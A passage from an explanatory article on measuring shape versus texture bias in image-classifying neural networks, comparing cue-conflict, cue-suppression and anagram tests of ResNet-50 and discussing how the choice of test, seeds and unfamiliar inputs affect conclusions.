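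The explanation is that each layer's weights respond strongly to certain patterns of activity in the layer before. Training inputs produce activity that fits these patterns well, but activity from unfamiliar inputs fits them less well, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers. The output then depends mainly on the network's *bias terms*, fixed numbers that each layer adds whatever the input. Kang and colleagues found that the combined effect of these terms was close to the best constant prediction.

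The researchers also found exceptions. Handwritten digits adversarially altered to cause errors produced larger signals than normal digits and moved the outputs further from the constant. When a network estimated people's ages from photographs, its estimates drifted towards the constant if the faces were blurred, but away from it if speckled noise was added. It estimated higher ages for the noisier faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

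None of these experiments set cues against each other, but the effect of such a drift on a forced choice is easy to work out. For the network with the score 3 × colour + 2 × shape, the standard formula 1 / (1 + e<sup>−score</sup>) converts the score into a probability of A. A red square scores 5, which gives 99.3%. If red squares and blue circles are equally common in training, the constant is a score of 0, or 50%. The table shows the output for a red circle as the signal shrinks.

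| Signal remaining | Score | Probability of A | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 73% | A |
| 50% | 0.5 | 62% | A |
| 10% | 0.1 | 52% | A |
| 1% | 0.01 | 50.2% | A |

If a test records only the label, the network appears to follow colour in every row, even though the two labels are almost equally probable in the last row. If another seed gives a probability of 49.8% there, its label is B, and the two networks appear to have opposite preferences despite nearly identical outputs. A forced choice can therefore make responses look more seed-dependent than they are.

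The drift can also look like a rule. If 80% of the training pictures are red squares, the constant is an 80% probability of A, or a score of about 1.39. With 10% of the signal left, a red circle scores 1.49 and a blue square 1.29, so the network labels both A. It seems to follow colour on the red circle and shape on the blue square, like a network that outputs A for anything red or square.

If the signals from the two cues shrink by different amounts, the label can reverse. When 30% of the colour signal and 60% of the shape signal remain, a red circle scores 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, so the network labels it B even though colour has the larger weight.

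A red circle combines two familiar properties and may cause little drift. The cat with elephant skin is more likely to cause drift because it resembles the sketches and artistic renditions on which Kang and colleagues observed the effect.

### Checking a conflict result

To draw conclusions about a training procedure, researchers need to run it with several seeds. If ten out of ten seeds follow colour, up to 26% of all possible seeds could still follow something else, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 out of 100, the limit falls to 3%. Similar scores on ordinary data don't show that seeds will behave alike on other data. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six seeds of a speech-recognition model. Their word error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in training, but by 8.57 points on a different collection.

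Researchers may also need to vary the training data. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) studied agents that operate a computer, and attributed at most 10% of the variation in their results to the training seed and more to the particular sample of training data. In the hardest setting, about 40% of runs scored around 0.09 and the rest around 0.80. No run scored near the average of about 0.52, so a study of conflict responses should report each run's result as well as the mean.

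Testing with a green line revealed that the maze agents were using colour channels. More seeds would not have revealed this if the test had always been a yellow gem against a red line. A shape-texture test likewise needs several shapes and textures, and conflicts in both directions. The choice of cue matters for large language models too. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) signalled the same demographic groups to models in different ways, such as through names or earlier dialogue, and reached different conclusions about bias depending on the cue. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the differences between cues were 5 to 18 times as large as the differences between repeated runs.

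Researchers should record the network's probabilities as well as its labels. If the probabilities are close to the class frequencies in the training data, the label may mean little. The input may have been too unfamiliar, or two strong cues may have nearly cancelled out. Testing an image with the same unusual appearance but agreeing cues, such as a cat shape filled with cat fur by the same style-transfer method, can help to separate these explanations. If the network gives one class a high probability for that image but not for the cat with elephant skin, the conflict is the more likely cause. If it gives no class a high probability for either image, the cause is probably the method of making the images.

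## Whether the verdict changes with the test: the dispute over texture bias

If reliance on texture is a property of a trained network, tests that alter its inputs in different ways should give roughly the same result. ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet is a good case to check because researchers have tested it on images with conflicting cues, missing cues and rearranged pieces. In the original conflict test, of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 78% matched the texture. Burgert and colleagues tested the same kind of network by suppressing one cue at a time and concluded that it is not inherently biased towards texture.

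### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

Burgert and colleagues suppress shape by cutting a picture into square patches and shuffling them. On a picture 224 pixels wide, a 3 × 3 grid gives patches about 75 pixels wide. Shuffling these breaks up a dog's outline but may leave its head whole, so they call this suppression of *global* shape. A 6 × 6 grid, with patches about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up parts such as the head, so they call it suppression of *local* shape. They suppress texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail such as fur but mostly preserves edges, and they remove colour by converting the picture to greyscale. None of these changes adds a cue that points to a different class.

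The test used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. Twenty people saw one version of each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose a category from an alphabetical grid or clicked "not clear". A network counted as right only if it gave the correct category a probability above 0.5. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Texture filtered | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
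|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer convolutional network) | 93% | 95% | 65% | 97% |
| CLIP (trained on pictures with captions) | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about as much accuracy from the texture filter as from the coarse shuffle, and far more from the fine shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. The modern training recipe more than doubled its accuracy after the fine shuffle, so the architecture alone does not explain that larger loss.

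The training data also matter. When the researchers trained ResNet-50s on medical images, the networks depended more on colour. Those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, perhaps because fields and residential areas have distinctive surface patterns but no fixed outline.

### How much of each cue is left

Comparing the losses is only fair if the changes remove similar amounts of each cue. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue remained in 800 ImageNet photographs, using fine detail as a proxy for texture and edge preservation as a proxy for shape. The filter left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, while the fine shuffle left all of the texture but only 18% of the shape.

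Suppose a network's score is 6 × texture + 5 × shape, and both cues equal 1 in an ordinary photograph, for a score of 11. The filter lowers the score to about 7.1, and the fine shuffle lowers it to about 6.9. Because the shuffle lowers it further, shape would seem to matter more, although this network gives texture the larger weight. Real networks are not this simple, and uneven removal may not explain a gap as wide as the one between 80% and 28%. But the ranking of the cues depends partly on how strong a filter and how fine a grid the researchers chose.

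The result also depends on the photographs. Most of the 800 in the main test were those a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. In a further test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy when the researchers filtered the texture and 24% when they disrupted local shape. Disrupting local shape again reduced accuracy more, and did so in 88% of the classes, but filtering the texture now reduced accuracy by 38%, compared with 20% in the main test.

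### Shuffled pictures are unfamiliar too

A suppression test avoids having two cues point to different answers, but it still uses inputs that the network never saw in training. A shuffled photograph has straight seams where unrelated patches meet. A 3 × 3 grid has four seams across the picture and a 6 × 6 grid has ten, so the finer shuffle removes more shape but also adds more artificial edges.

Networks can respond to the structure that an alteration introduces into an image. Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, removed regions of photographs and found that this changed how often a network predicted each class. In an example that Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce, a ResNet-50 classifies a picture of a flatworm with parts missing as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". It misclassifies the picture whether the missing regions are the most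 important, the least important or randomly selected. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a medical case in which covering unimportant regions makes a classifier more likely to predict "healthy" even though the tumour is still visible.

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the blocks in a shuffled picture may affect a network independently of the missing shape. They also note that some modern training methods resemble the alterations in their tests. One such method cuts pieces out of the training pictures. A ResNet-50 trained this way might do better on shuffled pictures because it depends less on local shape, or because it is more used to damaged pictures.

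Removing shape without creating seams can reduce accuracy much less. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis program, which keeps the local patterns but not their arrangement. The accuracy of VGG-16, another convolutional network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found the scrambled pictures much harder to recognize. The comparison with ResNet-50 is loose because the networks and scoring differ. The program also builds each picture to reproduce the statistics of VGG's internal responses, so VGG may classify these pictures unusually well. Even so, the size of the loss evidently depends on how the experimenter removes the shape.

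Unfamiliar inputs normally lower accuracy, so a small loss in a suppression test is easier to interpret than a large one. ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after the coarse shuffle despite the seams, so it did not *need* the global arrangement for most of these pictures. It may still have used the arrangement, since the network that gives 3 points for red and 2 for square also works when either cue is missing. The fall to 28% after the fine shuffle is harder to interpret. People still recognised about three-quarters of the finely shuffled pictures, so the pictures contained usable information. ResNet-50 may have failed because it depends on parts about the size of a head, or because the seams caused errors. Drawing the same seams on a photograph without moving the patches would help separate these explanations.

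### Faults in the original conflict images

In the original conflict test, style transfer covers the whole image, so a picture of an aeroplane with the texture of a clock also has clock texture across the sky. Burgert and colleagues point out that a convolutional network combines evidence from every part of a picture, so the background texture gives the texture class an advantage unrelated to the network's preference.

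In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) tested how much the background matters, using a procedure adapted from studies of how children extend the name of a new object to other objects. Each trial has three pictures. The first might be a cat's outline with elephant skin, the second the same outline with another texture, and the third another outline with elephant skin. They recorded the network's activity in the layer before its output and checked whether the second or third picture produced activity more like the first. Every trial therefore counts as a choice of shape or texture, whereas the original scoring discards answers that match neither.

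On the original images, ResNet-50 chose shape in only 2% of trials. The researchers then faded the background to white in steps, and every network chose shape more often at each step. With a completely white background, ResNet-50 chose shape slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance, and several other networks did so in 70 to 80% of trials. When the researchers also shrank the objects to a fifth of their size and kept them centred, every network chose shape in at least 90% of trials, including ResNet-50, whose weights had not changed.

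A white background removes texture and also gives the object a crisp outline. The first and second pictures had the same outline in the same place, so a network could match them by overlapping pixels. Even untrained ResNet-50s often chose shape. Placing the objects at random removed the overlap, but the trained networks still chose shape more often than texture.

In a final experiment with new shapes and textures at random positions, the untrained ResNet-50s chose shape at close to chance rates, and the trained one chose it more often. This is the best evidence in the study that training on ImageNet increases sensitivity to shape. But networks chose shape less often here than with familiar objects, and some preferred texture when the objects were large. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that "no single test seems to tell the whole story".

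*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* examines whether the original images contain the cues they should. If style transfer separated shape from texture, networks' accuracy at recognising each class's texture should be unrelated to their accuracy at recognising outlines. The two were correlated, which suggests that some shape information leaks into the texture. Recognition of the shape cue correlated with performance on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so it seems to reflect local contours more than the whole outline.

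The cues also differ in strength. A keyboard covered with elephant skin is hardly recognisable, and a bear disappears under the texture of a clock. When the researchers asked 22 people to name both cues in the original images, they got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. This may explain why the observers in the 2018 study still leaned towards shape when Geirhos and colleagues told them to click on the texture. The observers also answered by clicking on category icons, which Burgert and colleagues think encouraged them to match outlines.

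The scoring is also a problem because the shape share doesn't reflect how often a network recognises either cue, so it can rise even when shape recognition gets worse. In the paper's example, researchers gradually reduced the precision of the numbers stored in ResNets from 32 bits to 2. On the original images, the networks seemed to move towards shape as their accuracy on ordinary photographs fell, but separate measurements on new images showed them getting worse at recognising both cues.

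Another problem is that the original scoring considers only preselected classes. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", it gets credit for "cat" when "rabbit" is not on the list. When every class was allowed, most answers matched neither shape nor texture. But the restriction did not cause ResNet-50's preference for texture, since its texture share was 78% with the restriction and slightly over 80% without it.

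### Showing one cue at a time

The replacement images in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* each show either shape or texture, so the two cues don't conflict. A shape image has the object's contours in white on a black background. A texture image consists of rearranged patches from inside the object, without its boundary. The shape images come from ten classes that are easy to identify by shape, such as hourglass, and the texture images come from ten others that are easy to identify by texture, such as strawberry.

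With all classes allowed, convolutional networks recognised on average 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images, compared with 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures in the original conflict images. For each cue, the researchers also gave an image 1 point if the network ranked the correct class first, ½ if it ranked it second, and so on, then averaged the points across images. ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, so its texture share was about 50%, compared with 78% on the original conflict images.

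The scores make sense for BagNet-9, a network whose limits are known in advance. It sees only patches nine pixels wide, and it scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture. Its texture share on the original conflict test was also high, at about 94%, so an extreme case can be identified with the original images despite their faults.

The equal scores for ResNet-50 show that it recognises hourglasses from their contours about as well as it recognises strawberries from their surface, but not which cue it uses for a cat, which has both. The balance also depends on the classes, which the researchers chose for their distinctive shape or texture. When they included less distinctive classes, the measured effect of training methods meant to favour shape was no longer statistically significant. So neither a texture share of 50% nor one of 78% is a general fact about ResNet-50.

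The paper also ran other tests on the three ResNet-50s whose training rewarded shape. As on the original conflict images, they showed no significant shift in the test by Tartaglini and colleagues. They shifted towards texture in the suppression test by Burgert and colleagues, and towards shape on the replacement images. The paper counts the last result in favour of the replacement images because it matches the purpose of the training. That assumes the training worked as intended, and three networks are very few. But the comparison shows that the choice of test can change a single network's score and also reverse the conclusion about the effect of training.

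### Both tests on the same networks

Most of these comparisons involve photographs, in which cues are correlated but not perfectly tied. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, a position paper, describes an experiment much closer to the red squares and blue circles. Every square in training has a striped texture and every circle a dotted one, so either cue is enough. The objects vary in size and position within pictures 28 pixels wide, and the texture stays inside the object, which avoids the background problem. Kayyam trained several kinds of network ten times each and tested them in four ways:

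- with the training combinations
- with the textures swapped between squares and circles
- with texture filling the whole picture, so that no shape remained
- with the shape alone, without its texture

All the networks did almost perfectly on the training combinations. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks' answers mostly followed texture. The networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The conflict and suppression tests therefore gave the same ranking, with texture above shape.

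This agreement is better evidence than either test alone, because a network that gave equal weight to both cues would have to favour texture by accident on two different kinds of unfamiliar input. But the two suppression tests were not equally severe. The texture-only pictures contain more texture than any training picture, while the shape-only pictures contain an object with no pattern, which may produce a weaker signal and move the output closer to a constant. Kayyam notes that removing shape while keeping texture is much harder than the reverse.

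Kayyam argues that texture bias comes from the architecture of convolutional networks and that more data will not remove it. The experiment gives this limited support, because a plain fully connected network and a vision transformer, which lacks the usual convolutional layers, also did better with texture alone. In such small pictures, stripes and dots may be easier to detect than outlines of varying size, whatever the architecture. A convolutional network that suppresses all but its strongest internal responses moved towards shape, but it showed no improvement with Kayyam's textured digits and clothing. The results with medical and aerial images also count against a purely architectural explanation, since ResNet-50s came to depend on different cues despite sharing the same architecture.

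### What counts as shape

Part of the dispute is over the word "shape". Geirhos and colleagues compared texture with "global object shapes" when they introduced the texture hypothesis. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 can mostly do without global shape, which fits that hypothesis. They disagree with the hypothesis because they count the medium-sized parts destroyed by the fine shuffle as local shape.

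An eye or a wheel can count as shape or texture, depending on the definition. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, so they would count an eye as shape. Style transfer doesn't make this distinction. It reproduces whatever local patterns the texture photograph contains, including the small bottles in the "bottle" textures, so a network that recognised one of those bottles would be scored as using texture. Kayyam writes in the paper's abstract that much of the disagreement comes from this confusion between sensitivity to local contours and an understanding of global shape.

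"Global shape" includes more than an object's outer contour. Baker, Cutler and colleagues point out in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* that many tests use only this contour, although shading and internal contours also convey shape.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, tested whether a network that ignores texture must be using global shape. Each trial has an original photograph and two scrambled versions with the same local patterns, and the right answer is the original. The network's choice is the picture whose internal representation differs most from the other two. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. People were right 85.5% of the time and an ordinary ResNet-50 69.4%. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs was right only 52.6% of the time, even though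 it has a very high shape share in the conflict test.

Its low score may have another cause. The original is the only real photograph in each trial, so a network could identify it by the absence of the traces that the scrambling program leaves in the other images. Training on repainted photographs may teach a network to ignore such traces, which would lower its score without making it less sensitive to shape.

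*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by generating pairs of pictures from the same 16 pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. The local patterns are identical and neither picture contains a cue for the other class, so only the arrangement can distinguish them. A network scores on a pair only if it names both objects correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on about 1% of pairs.

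ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The networks that see only small patches scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the joins between pieces probably do not reveal the answer. Training on repainted photographs raised networks' shape share in the conflict test but hardly changed this score. The result supports Wen and colleagues' conclusion without the same weakness.

Networks that are equally good at ordinary recognition also scored differently. Two vision transformers of the same size each classified about 75% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The one trained on labelled photographs succeeded on 23.6% of the pairs, and the one trained to match pictures with text succeeded on 77.8%. These pictures are unfamiliar too, since the objects appear in a uniform black-paint style. Doshi and colleagues reply that even the low-scoring networks could recognise single pictures from the set, so the style alone doesn't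 explain their failures.

### What the tests agree on

The table collects the results for ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. The studies did not all use the same copy of the network.

| Test | Change to the picture | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | Shape and texture from different classes | 78% texture share |
| Tartaglini and colleagues | The same images on a white background | Slightly more shape choices than texture choices |
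| Burgert and colleagues | Texture filtered | 80% of accuracy kept |
| Burgert and colleagues | Coarse shuffle, then fine shuffle | 83% kept, then 28% |
| *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* | One cue shown alone | Almost equal scores |
| Doshi and colleagues | Same pieces, different arrangement | Both objects named in 16.7% of pairs |

These results consistently indicate that ResNet-50 makes limited use of the global arrangement of parts. It usually recognises an object after a coarse shuffle, and it usually fails when the arrangement is the only thing that distinguishes two objects. Unfamiliarity could explain some of the failures with anagrams, but it can't easily explain the successes with shuffled pictures. The results do not support a single number for how much the network relies on texture. It is still unclear whether texture or local shape contributes more, and the answer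 would depend on how the two are defined.

The original images probably exaggerate the preference for texture. Researchers can correct many of their faults by keeping the texture inside the object, checking that people can recognise both cues, allowing every class as an answer and reporting the two recognition rates separately. These corrections don't make a cat with elephant skin a familiar combination. Kayyam's squares and circles have little leakage and a plain background, but no network saw a dotted square in training either.

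Better images therefore give a better measure of how a network responds when recognisable cues disagree. To find out whether it used the same cue on ordinary photographs, researchers would still need to connect its responses to the two kinds of image, for instance by changing a normal cat into the hybrid in small steps. Nobody did this in the experiments above. Tartaglini and colleagues did change their pictures gradually, but they started with a cat that already had the skin of an elephant.
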